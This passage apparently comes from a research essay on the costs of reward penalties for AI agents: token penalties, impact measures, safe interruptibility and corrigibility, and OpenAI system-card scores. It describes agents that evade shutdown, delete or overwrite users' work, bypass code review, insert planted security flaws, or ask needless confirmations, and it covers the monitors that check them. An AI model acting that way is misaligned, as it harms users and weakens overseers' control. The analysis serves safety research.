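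A second developer has used a token-related penalty in a released product. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how JetBrains, a programming-tools company, trained a model with a smaller reward for a correct answer the more it used phrases such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, maths answers averaged 7.3 of these phrases without the penalty and 0.6 in the production version. JetBrains wanted to stop a model meant to answer directly from thinking aloud. Fewer such phrases usually mean fewer tokens, but readers would welcome the change even if inference were free.

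Moonshot's later models are less clear evidence. According to Aesop Academy (2026), the company claimed in June that Kimi K2.7-Code used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6 on equivalent tasks, as a deliberate remedy for "overthinking". The Executive Brief's headline, *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*, suggests some caution. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show which terms were in the reward, because a company can shorten reasoning by other means, such as training on shorter examples.

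### Who keeps the saving

The developer doesn't always keep the money saved when a model uses fewer tokens. In the earlier example, a task uses $0.40 of inference and the token penalty cuts that by 30%. Suppose a developer that bills by the token charges $1.00 for the same amount of work. The table leaves out the small cost of extra failures and holds the number of tasks constant.

| Dollars per task (invented) | Change in revenue | Change in inference cost | Change in profit |
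|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Billing by the token, same price per token | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Billing by the token, price per token up 43% | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Developer's own use | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

With a flat subscription, the customer pays the same each month and the developer keeps the whole saving. Heavy users cost the most to serve, so the developer gains most when their agents use fewer tokens. But subscribers may respond by giving the agent more work. If they run 43% more tasks, the inference bill returns to its original level, and the developer gains only whatever the customers' greater satisfaction is worth to it.

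Billing by the token reverses the incentive, at least at first. The developer in the example saves 12 cents per task but loses 30 cents of revenue. To recover its former profit at the same price per token, it has to sell 43% more tasks. It might manage this if customers compare prices per finished task, because a model that uses fewer tokens costs them less than a rival with the same price per token. Conversely, Arora and Zanette mention the risk that a developer with high inference costs may have to operate at a loss to match a competitor's offer.

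The developer can also raise its price per token. If it charges 43% more for a model that uses 30% fewer tokens, the customer's bill stays the same and the developer keeps the saving. This works only if customers look beyond the list price and measure tokens per task, which is harder to compare. In Tsoy's model, subscriptions were likewise more profitable for the provider than token-based fees, though for a different reason.

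Token billing may even encourage developers to make answers longer or overstate their length. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco et al., 2025) showed that token billing gives providers a financial reason to misreport how many tokens an answer took, and that customers can't tell whether they do. The same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could report more tokens than the model produced. The paper proposed charging by the character instead. Hidden reasoning makes the problem worse, because customers pay for tokens they never see.

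Overstating a token count is more tempting than making the model write more, since tokens that exist only on the invoice cost nothing to produce. But the result concerns incentives and doesn't show that any provider cheats. An honest developer can also lose interest in brevity, set a low weight on the token penalty, and let its models reason at length.

Customers notice their bills. In mid-2025, Cursor moved its main plan from a set number of requests to a budget based on the price of the tokens used. Users complained about unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. Cursor bought much of its computing from model developers, so complaints like these have to reach developers through an intermediary, as they did after the PocketOS deletion. But a token bill arrives every month, while a given customer may never experience a rare accident. A company that buys tokens in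 bulk can see at once that one model costs more than another for the same jobs, and can switch.

When a developer uses its own agents, using fewer tokens saves it money and gets its programmers their results sooner. Shorter attempts also make training cheaper, because the developer pays for every attempt the model makes at a problem. Liu and colleagues note that truncation shortens training because it stops long attempts at the limit, whereas some other penalties let them run to the end. So even a company that sells all its inference by the token has a reason to discourage long answers during training.

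A shortage of computing power also strengthens the case for using fewer tokens. If hardware is running at full capacity and each task needs 30% fewer tokens, the same machines can complete 43% more tasks. A company that sells subscriptions can then accept more customers. A company that bills by the token sells every token it can produce either way, so using fewer per task no longer reduces its revenue, and it can serve customers it would otherwise have turned away. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching its K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

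When a developer such as Moonshot publishes a model's parameters, other companies can run the model on their own hardware and keep whatever money a token penalty saves. Moonshot gains from this only indirectly, for instance if a reputation for low running costs brings customers to its own service.

### Frugal models at expensive settings

If developers profit when models use fewer tokens, one might expect newer models to use fewer for the same work, and some do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that the model matched the best score of its smaller Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens and Sonnet 4.5 cost $15, so a customer would have paid 60% less for output on that benchmark with Opus. This resembles the case in which a frugal model costs more per token and both the developer and the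 customer gain.

By contrast, Opus 4.7 reportedly cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had not changed its prices per token. Its default effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on a task, was also higher. The user or the developer can change this setting without further training.

The effort setting makes it hard to tell from a customer's bill whether a model was trained with a token penalty. In an invented example, an old model uses 10,000 tokens for a task at low effort, 20,000 at medium and 40,000 at high. Its successor was trained more heavily to save tokens and uses 20% fewer at every setting. If the developer also raises the default from medium to high, the task goes from 20,000 tokens to 32,000, and the customer pays 60% more at the same price per token. Conversely, a developer could remove the token penalty, lower the default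 and report a saving.

Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 also depends on the effort setting. The model used 76% fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.5 at medium effort and 48% fewer at the highest effort, where it scored 4.3 percentage points higher. Opus 4.5 is the more capable model, and capable models may need fewer attempts to solve a problem. A new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can change the count even if the model writes the same words. These figures therefore don't show how much of the reduction came from a penalty.

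| Comparison | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking with and without Toggle | Output down 25–30% | Few, because Moonshot tested the method directly |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2 Thinking | Fewer tokens on six of seven benchmarks | Further training and greater ability |
| Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Output down 76% at equal score | Greater ability and a medium effort setting |
| K2.7-Code and K2.6 | Reasoning down about 30%, by Moonshot's account | Training on shorter examples or choice of tasks |
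| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | Cost per task up 30–40% | Higher default effort or a different token count |

Only the first comparison isolates a training method. The K2.5 figures also show that a model trained with a token penalty can still use many more tokens than a competitor. On the 2025 AIME, K2.5 used an average of 25,000 tokens, down from K2 Thinking's 30,000, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 15,000 and scored only about one point lower. On each of the seven benchmarks, K2.5 used about 1.4 to 2 times as many tokens as Gemini. Moonshot had described its penalties in detail, but Google's rewards are largely unknown.

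Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the most recent Kimi model would use maximum thinking effort by default at launch, with lower-effort settings to follow. This is surprising for a company that soon ran short of computing power. One likely reason is that a launch attracts comparisons with rival models, and the highest setting shows the model at its best. A company can train a model to avoid wasting tokens and still run it at maximum effort by default.

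### How much of this cost explains

An expensive default makes more sense when the value of the task is considered. In the break-even example, the token penalty saved $0.12 on a task worth $2, so it would no longer save money overall if it made the agent fail an extra 6% of tasks. If the task were worth $20, the limit would fall to 0.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 55% less but scored nearly three percentage points lower on AIME. If inference costs $0.40 per task, the shorter output saves $0.22, while the lower accuracy loses about $0.06 on $2 tasks and $0.57 on $20 tasks. A developer that cares only about money should therefore want brief answers to easy questions and long reasoning on valuable work.

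The published rewards mostly fit this pattern. Toggle enforces its budget only on problems the model can already solve, and the search agent in *One Policy, Any Budget* economizes less when a question is difficult. Liu and colleagues tried a version that halves the token limit for questions the model gets right more than half the time. Each of these methods removes tokens where they add least. If developers wanted low bills above all, they would have little reason to treat easy and hard problems differently.

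Cost is still the best-documented reason for keeping the penalty. All three Kimi reports mention it, and Moonshot saves money in training and on its own subscriptions without anyone having to sue or complain. But the sceptic's third premise is too simple. A token penalty benefits a developer financially if it sells subscriptions, uses its own agents or lacks computing power. A developer that bills by the token and has spare capacity gains only if customers respond to lower bills with more business or accept a higher price per token. Comparing companies that earn most of their money from subscriptions with those that bill mainly by the token could test whether the second group weakens the penalty over time, but too few companies publish their training rewards.

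The penalty has also lasted because developers found ways to limit the harm it did to performance. Early versions could slow training, lower accuracy or leave a model unable to think for longer when it needed to. Moonshot and others kept adjusting the penalty until they had reduced these problems, and the prospect of a smaller computing bill gave them a reason to continue. Impact and authorisation penalties might also cause fewer failed tasks after several rounds of similar adjustment, so losses measured in an early version could overstate the eventual loss.

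## What penalties on impact, permissions and interruption cost

Token penalties came to reduce performance less, partly because developers can count tokens exactly and soon see whether a new version of the penalty works better. Damage, authorisation and resistance to being stopped are harder to measure. Researchers have proposed ways to measure them since the mid-2010s, mostly for agents in tiny simulated worlds. Experiments on language-model agents have only recently begun to show how much useful work a developer might lose by penalising these behaviours.

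### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest impact penalty checks whether the agent could still get back to a baseline, such as the state in which it started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. They proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over every possible state of the world:

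$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\max\big(\rho(\text{baseline},s)-\rho(\text{now},s),\,0\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible states, and $\rho(x,s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to state $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a laptop holds three files that the agent can delete but not restore. Each file either exists or doesn't, so the agent can reach eight states at the start. Deleting one file rules out the four states that contain it, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Deleting two rules out six states, which gives a penalty of 0.75. Each further deletion raises the penalty by a smaller amount. The penalty is the same for deleting a doctoral thesis as for deleting an old log file, because every state has the same weight. A developer also couldn't list the states of a real computer, because just 300 such files have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

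The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the world close to its starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

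A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes both incentives but misses delayed damage. An agent that puts a vase on the belt escapes the penalty because the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison. To catch delayed damage, the developer has to simulate what happens next with and without the action.

A booking system like the one PocketOS ran has the same difficulties. Customers add bookings while the agent works, so a penalty for changes from the starting state would favour an agent that blocked new bookings. An agent could also schedule a clean-up job that destroys nothing until midnight. To penalise that correctly, the developer would need a copy of the system to run forward twice for each doubtful action.

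### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact through goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

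$R$ is the task reward and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal $i$ from then on if it took action $a$ in situation $s$. The denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever units the goals use.

The table applies the formula to the laptop agent, using three other goals and invented values. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

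| Action | Work on the project | Edit photos | Install software | Total change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete caches | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Delete the project folder | 0 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 0.58 |

The agent correctly prefers to delete the caches, but it loses 0.14 points for making the room for new software that the user wanted. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

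The other goals don't have to relate to the damage. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to discourage side effects in a small grid world. Choosing the penalty's weight takes more care. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and any chance of pursuing the other goals.

A reasonable-looking comparison can make the penalty for disabling an off switch too small. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If each step's reward is worth 0.996 times the previous step's, staying on forever is worth 250. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off would therefore give a penalty of 250. But the formula compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent can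 still disable it, so the penalty is only 1. The agent that learned by trial and error failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps ahead, which again requires a model of the environment.

The grid-world agent learned all these values in 6,000 practice runs. A developer training a coding agent would have to estimate how each command affects many unrelated goals, on systems with far more possible situations.

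### Accepting a stop

Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid actions it needs. Suppose a programmer stops the laptop agent whenever it opens the photo folder. If the stopped runs score badly, the agent may learn to avoid that folder even when the task requires it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016 to address this problem. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them.

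Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a common algorithm, has this property under suitable conditions because it values an action by the best that could follow. Sarsa, another algorithm, values an action by what the agent did next, including any forced stop, so it needed a modification to gain the property.

Language-model agents usually learn from the scores of whole runs, which makes them more like Sarsa in this respect. A developer could leave interrupted runs out of training so that the agent isn't penalized for being stopped. But the agent would still earn the point for any run in which it evaded interruption and finished the task.

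Corrigibility is more demanding. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though its goals give it reasons to resist. It should also avoid deceiving them and help keep the shutdown mechanism working. Turner and colleagues, citing this work, add that the agent should accept shutdown without an incentive to shut itself down.

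The earlier laptop example shows why that balance is difficult. With only the token penalty, the agent scored 0.90 for ignoring a stop request and −0.05 for obeying it. Soares and colleagues considered compensating an agent for such a difference, which here would take 0.95 points. The agent gains by resisting if the compensation is smaller, and by provoking the user into stopping it if the compensation is larger. At exactly 0.95 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the stop button working. They found no solution that met all their conditions.

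*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later proved that a particular agent design is corrigible in a broad range of simulated universes. The proof applies to an agent that leaves its reward function unchanged whenever doing so loses it nothing. A developer can't apply the proof directly to a language model, because the model's goals, if it has any, aren't contained in a separate function.

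The authorisation term penalises the agent for ignoring a request to stop, without rewarding it for being stopped. But the penalty applies only after the user objects. An agent that hides its work until the job is done may never receive that request, so the developer also has to detect concealment.

### Measuring restraint

The designs need much more from a developer than a token counter.

| Penalty | What the training program has to establish | What the developer needs |
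|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How many the agent used | A counter |
| Impact | What changed because of the agent, and whether it matters | A baseline, a simulation and some way to value the changes |
| Permissions | Whether the user authorised the action | A record of permissions and a judge of what the user meant |
| Interruption | Whether the agent stopped, and whether it tried to avoid the request | Stop requests during training and a check for evasion |

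Part of the problem has an inexpensive solution. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect: calculating something, reading data, making a change that the agent can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. A program can then replay a run and count the irreversible actions that the user hadn't confirmed, without a human or AI judge. On the main test, the original model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times.

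Kovalenko and Redchych then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of good conduct. It completed 99% of tasks of familiar kinds, up from 53%, and 83% of tasks in an online shop it had never seen, up from 74%. The examples taught the model both how to do the tasks and when to ask for confirmation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of restraint on completion rates. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the shop, because the model had tied it to the names of familiar tools.

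Labels work best when each tool has one purpose. A coding agent's command line can list a folder or erase it, so the label would have to depend on the command. A label also can't show whether the user wanted a particular deletion. The agent can ask, but only if it notices that it is unsure. In the simulated office, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a name could refer to more than one.

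### Favours that bypass review

An agent's technical permissions can allow actions that violate its organisation's rules. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied this with pairs of agents sharing a simulated code repository. One agent needed a change to the other's file. The agent was supposed to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable. The file's owner could make the change, although nobody had told it to help and it earned nothing for doing so.

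Some tasks contained a trap, in which the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team. A more careful change would have helped the first agent without harming anyone. Choudhury and colleagues ran 200 of these tasks under each of several conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In one condition, both agents lost 10 points each time an absent team's test failed, the same number an agent earned for passing one of its own tests. In other conditions, the agents received reports of earlier failures but lost no points. The counts of harmful favours below are calculated from the published percentages.

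| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Requester's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| Report of failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Report tracing failures to their cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, avoiding 34, but requesters had 14 fewer tasks completed. If each task is worth $2, as in the break-even example, the lost work is worth $28. The developer would break even if it bore an average of about 82 cents of the damage from each harmful favour avoided. If it bore 10% of the damage, each favour would have to cause an average of a little over $8 of damage for the developer to break even.

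Every task in this comparison was a trap, so the results probably make the penalty look better than it would in ordinary work. Traps are presumably much rarer there, and an overcautious agent would lose tasks without preventing any harm. In one case, the owner without the penalty made a harmless change to how long a service kept its logs. With the penalty, the owner approved the same change but left it for the absent reviewer.

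The reports of failures prevented almost as much harm, and the requesters completed more tasks than before. Presumably a report that names the broken service is more useful to an agent than a deduction of 20 points. The results suggest that much of the penalty's downside came from its crude signal, but the experiment used only one model and 20 sequences of ten tasks per condition. It also put the penalty in the agents' instructions and didn't train the model, so a similar term in a training reward could have a larger or smaller effect.

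Permission restraint reduced task completion far more when the agents had no authorised way to finish. In another condition, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required. The favours stopped, and the requesters completed none of their tasks. When the reviewer was always available, the favours also stopped, but the requesters succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 54% when the reviewer was present only for the warm-up tasks. Much of the loss from permission restraint therefore depends on how quickly someone answers the agent's requests, which a developer can't change through the training reward.

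Models also differed greatly without any penalty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours on about 29% of the tasks in the main experiment, and at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks did harm. For the other three models, the harmful share ranged from 25% to 75%. The experiment can't show which part of Claude's training caused the difference.

### A limit on average harm

Choosing the weight of a penalty is easier if the system can adjust it after seeing the results. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation in this way for agents already in use. The agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. A group of weaker models, the overseers, also scores each action. The penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system takes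 the action with the highest usefulness after the penalty, then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the highest average rate of harm the operator will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\eta$ at 0.3, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action.

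Overman and Bayati proved that the average rate of harm over the first $t+1$ decisions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and about 0.1 after 10,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

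But the default must never do harm, and someone has to observe the harm from each action and report it to the system. Overman and Bayati show that the limit loosens only moderately if reports are late or somewhat inaccurate. They also warn that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because an acceptable average can include one disastrous action.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the most thorough had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had secretly told the agent to insert.

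| Selection method | Patches with an inserted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Overseers, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Overseers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% |

Meeting the 5% target roughly halved the number of problems solved. A developer would rarely accept such a loss, but few agents have secret orders to sabotage half of their best work, as this one did. Part of the loss arose because the safe default was the patch made with the least effort, so it was less thorough. The formula may have added to the loss, because it penalises a patch equally whether the overseers like it more or less than the default.

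Performance suffered less in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal or betray people to get ahead. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the game score. With a 5% target, they fell to 6.2%, but the score dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

The method also requires extra inference. In the software test, choosing a patch for each problem took 30 overseer calls. Because the method works outside the model, a company could loosen the target or switch the method off in an afternoon, without any training.

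### Training an agent to ask

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 simulated tasks, one almost identical to the laptop example. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of runs, making runs like the higher-scoring one in each pair more likely.

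Before safety training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity. When a user asked to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without giving the amount, one model guessed the dose and changed the record. After the training, it asked what the dose should be.

Safety training at the standard setting raised the average safety score across the four models and two evaluators from 1.35 to 2.18. It lowered the average helpfulness score by about a quarter, from 2.22 to 1.69. Across all the ways Plaut trained the models, larger safety gains generally came with larger helpfulness losses, and training on both scores together didn't avoid the trade-off.

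This probably overstates how much helpfulness an agent loses by asking. The simulated user never answered, so a run ended when the agent asked a question. Offering clear options without acting typically earned 2 points for helpfulness, while completing the task earned 3. A real user could reply and let the agent continue, which would take a little more time and some extra tokens. Looking up the missing information and then acting safely could earn full marks on both scores, but the trained models didn't learn to do this consistently.

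Larger commercial models came closer. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.45 for safety and 2.58 for helpfulness on the same tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-4.1, was equally helpful but scored only 1.56 for safety. The comparison doesn't show how OpenAI trained either model, but an agent can evidently become much more restrained without becoming less helpful.

### What survives later training

Plaut also took the models he had trained for safety and trained them further on helpfulness alone. He measured how much of the safety gain survived:

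$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety then helpfulness}-\text{helpfulness only}}{\text{safety only}-\text{helpfulness only}}$$

At the standard setting, the average safety score was 2.05 for models trained for safety and then helpfulness, 1.46 for those trained only for helpfulness, and 2.18 for those trained only for safety. The models trained for both therefore scored 0.59 above the helpfulness-only models, which is 82% of the 0.72 difference between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. Plaut calculated this share for each model before averaging and got 84%.

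The helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo much. On its own, it left the original models' average helpfulness almost unchanged, at about 2.2. Plaut doubts that ineffective training explains the result but says he hasn't ruled it out. He also tested only one training method and one set of tasks.

Even if the result is right, it concerns a habit that one model has learned, not whether restraint would last into later models. If the developer built its next model from scratch without the safety training, that model would correspond to "helpfulness only", where persistence is zero by definition. Some restraint might carry over if the developer started from the old model's parameters instead, but it would still have dropped the safety training.

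### Poor measurement or a missing payer

The break-even rule can separate the two explanations for why impact penalties might disappear. Suppose a judge scores an agent's actions during training, and the agent learns to avoid whatever the judge flags. The penalty is worth keeping if

$$b\,q\,H>f\,V$$

where $b$ is the borne share, $H$ is the expected harm per task without the penalty, $q$ is the share of that harm the judge catches, $f$ is the share of tasks lost to false alarms, and $V$ is the value of a task.

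Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent does an average of $0.10 of harm per task, the judge catches 80% of it, and a task is worth $2. If false alarms make the agent lose 2% of tasks, the developer has to bear half of the harm for the penalty to break even. If a better judge reduces that loss to 0.2%, the developer only has to bear 5%. With a worse judge that raises it to 5%, the penalty loses money even for a developer that pays for all the damage. But if the developer bears none of the harm, a penalty that costs anything at all loses money, however good the judge is.

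For damage to users, measurement is probably a larger obstacle than incentives. Developers bear some of this harm because users can complain or leave. Tool labels or tests can identify many destructive actions with little effort, but judging what a user meant will remain difficult even for a developer with a strong incentive to do it. Better measurement helps less with harm to third parties, because developers may bear almost none of it.

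The two obstacles are also connected, because part of what looks like a measurement problem comes from nobody paying to develop the measurements. Developers had to count tokens anyway to bill customers and plan their computing. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, by contrast, the reports reduced harm with no apparent drawback, but only because somebody had written tests for the absent teams' services. A company has little reason to write such tests for strangers.

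No developer's account discussed so far reports using relative reachability or attainable utility preservation in a commercial model, though a company could use such a measure without disclosing it. OpenAI's planned reward models would judge whether actions are unsafe rather than formally measure impact. OpenAI also trains its coding models to preserve users' edits, which doesn't require a formal impact measure because a program can in principle compare the files before and after the agent's work.

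## What happened to one restraint over successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's training against overwriting a user's edits is a good test of whether a restraint lasts, because the customer suffers most of the damage, a program can detect it, and OpenAI has published scores for several generations of models. The scores appear in system cards, which describe the safety tests a developer ran on a new model. Between November 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI introduced this training, removed a related safeguard so that its agents could work more independently, and had to explain why one of them had deleted users' files.

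### Rewarding an agent for keeping edits

Programmers often keep editing a project while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works on it. Suppose the agent is redesigning the checkout page of an online shop, and the programmer corrects a price in the same file. The agent finds a line it didn't write, and its tests may start to fail. It can easily restore an earlier version of the file, but this erases the programmer's correction.

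OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says the company had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had another model play the user and make edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent was rewarded if it did not revert them during the run.

This reward works like an impact penalty on reverting edits. If it is smaller than the reward for completing the task, training favours keeping the edits when the model can finish the task without erasing them, but erasing them when it can't. OpenAI's description doesn't give the size of the reward.

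OpenAI built a test to check whether the training had worked. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. If the score is the share of runs in which the agent avoided destructive actions, the failure rate fell from 34% to 25% over the three models. Some of the improvement may have come from greater general ability, because OpenAI compared the new model with older ones and not with an otherwise identical model trained without the simulated user.

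In February 2026 OpenAI used the same training for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI could remove these instructions in minutes, but removing the trained habit would require more training.

The training covers only a narrow kind of damage. An agent that has learned to leave a colleague's changes alone may still delete the wrong cloud server, because no one's edits are involved.

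### Scores before and after GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on a later version of the test for three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The table combines these scores with the earlier ones.

| Model | Date of card | Avoided destructive actions | Also completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 | Not reported |
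| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores from November and July aren't directly comparable. In the July version, OpenAI planted changes and data where the agent was likely to overwrite them, and added a combined score for completing the task without overwriting them. The combined score matters because an agent that does nothing would get full marks for avoidance.

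For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also stopped relying on the extra prompts that had told earlier models to be cautious, both in testing and after release. It said it had trained the new models to avoid overwriting data while working more autonomously. If GPT-5.5 still had the cautious prompts when it scored 0.88, the gap between its score and Sol's reflects both the missing prompts and any change in training.

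OpenAI points out that Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score, but harmless and destructive failures are weighted equally in that score. Subtracting the combined score from the avoidance score gives the share of harmless failures, assuming both scores are shares of the same tasks.

| Outcome per 100 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without overwriting | 44 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
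| Not completed, nothing overwritten | 44 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Overwrote changes or data | 12 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Sol completed no more tasks safely than GPT-5.5 did. It overwrote something in five more tasks per 100 and failed harmlessly in five fewer. Most users would consider this worse, since retrying a failed task is easier than recreating lost work. The difference could be due to chance. If the test had 200 tasks, a gap of five percentage points between two equally careful models would not be unusual.

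### The cost of asking too often

A customer might still prefer the less cautious agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cautious prompts lead to one unnecessary question in every five tasks. If a programmer paid $40 an hour spends a minute and a half answering each question, it costs $1, or an average of $0.20 per task. Suppose also that the user's edits conflict with the agent's in 1% of tasks, and that in those tasks the agent overwrites the user's edits five percentage points more often without the prompts. Removing the prompts then adds one overwrite per 2,000 tasks. If each overwrite destroys $100 of work, the customer saves $0.20 per task by removing the prompts and loses $0.05. The prompts are worth keeping only if the average overwrite costs more than $400.

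OpenAI treats unnecessary questions as a fault. The GPT-5.6 card includes a test called Confirmation Consent, which concerns agents that avoid a task by asking for permission when the request is clear and no policy requires them to ask. OpenAI lists it among tests of misaligned behaviour, alongside one for agents that destroy a user's changes. The test measures whether a monitoring model can detect the behaviour from the agent's written reasoning, so it doesn't show that OpenAI penalises unnecessary questions in training. But a company that considers them a fault has a reason to penalise them.

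The move towards autonomy evidently didn't stop the models from asking for confirmation in the situations that OpenAI had defined as risky. In tests of agents operating a computer, Sol scored 0.98 for seeking confirmation of financial transactions, 0.99 for important communications and 0.93 for other actions. GPT-5.5 had scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94.

Businesses that build products on the models can also set their own confirmation policies, which OpenAI trains the models to follow along with its own rules for high-risk actions. One shop might require an employee to approve every refund, while another might let the agent approve refunds of up to $50. This fits the view that customers will pay for an agent that respects their settings. But a customer can also choose a loose policy whose consequences fall on other people. Those people then depend on OpenAI's own rules for protection, but have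 no say in how strict those rules are.

### Overreach in simulated work

Sol's results were worse on a broader measure. To predict how the model would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI replayed its own employees' work:

1. It collected past sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.5 or an early version of Sol.
2. It kept each conversation up to a certain point and had both GPT-5.5 and the finished Sol continue from there.
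3. Another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the code as it had been at the time and records of earlier responses.
4. A monitoring model classified any misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. OpenAI's examples are deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan, and OpenAI did not observe Sol taking any.

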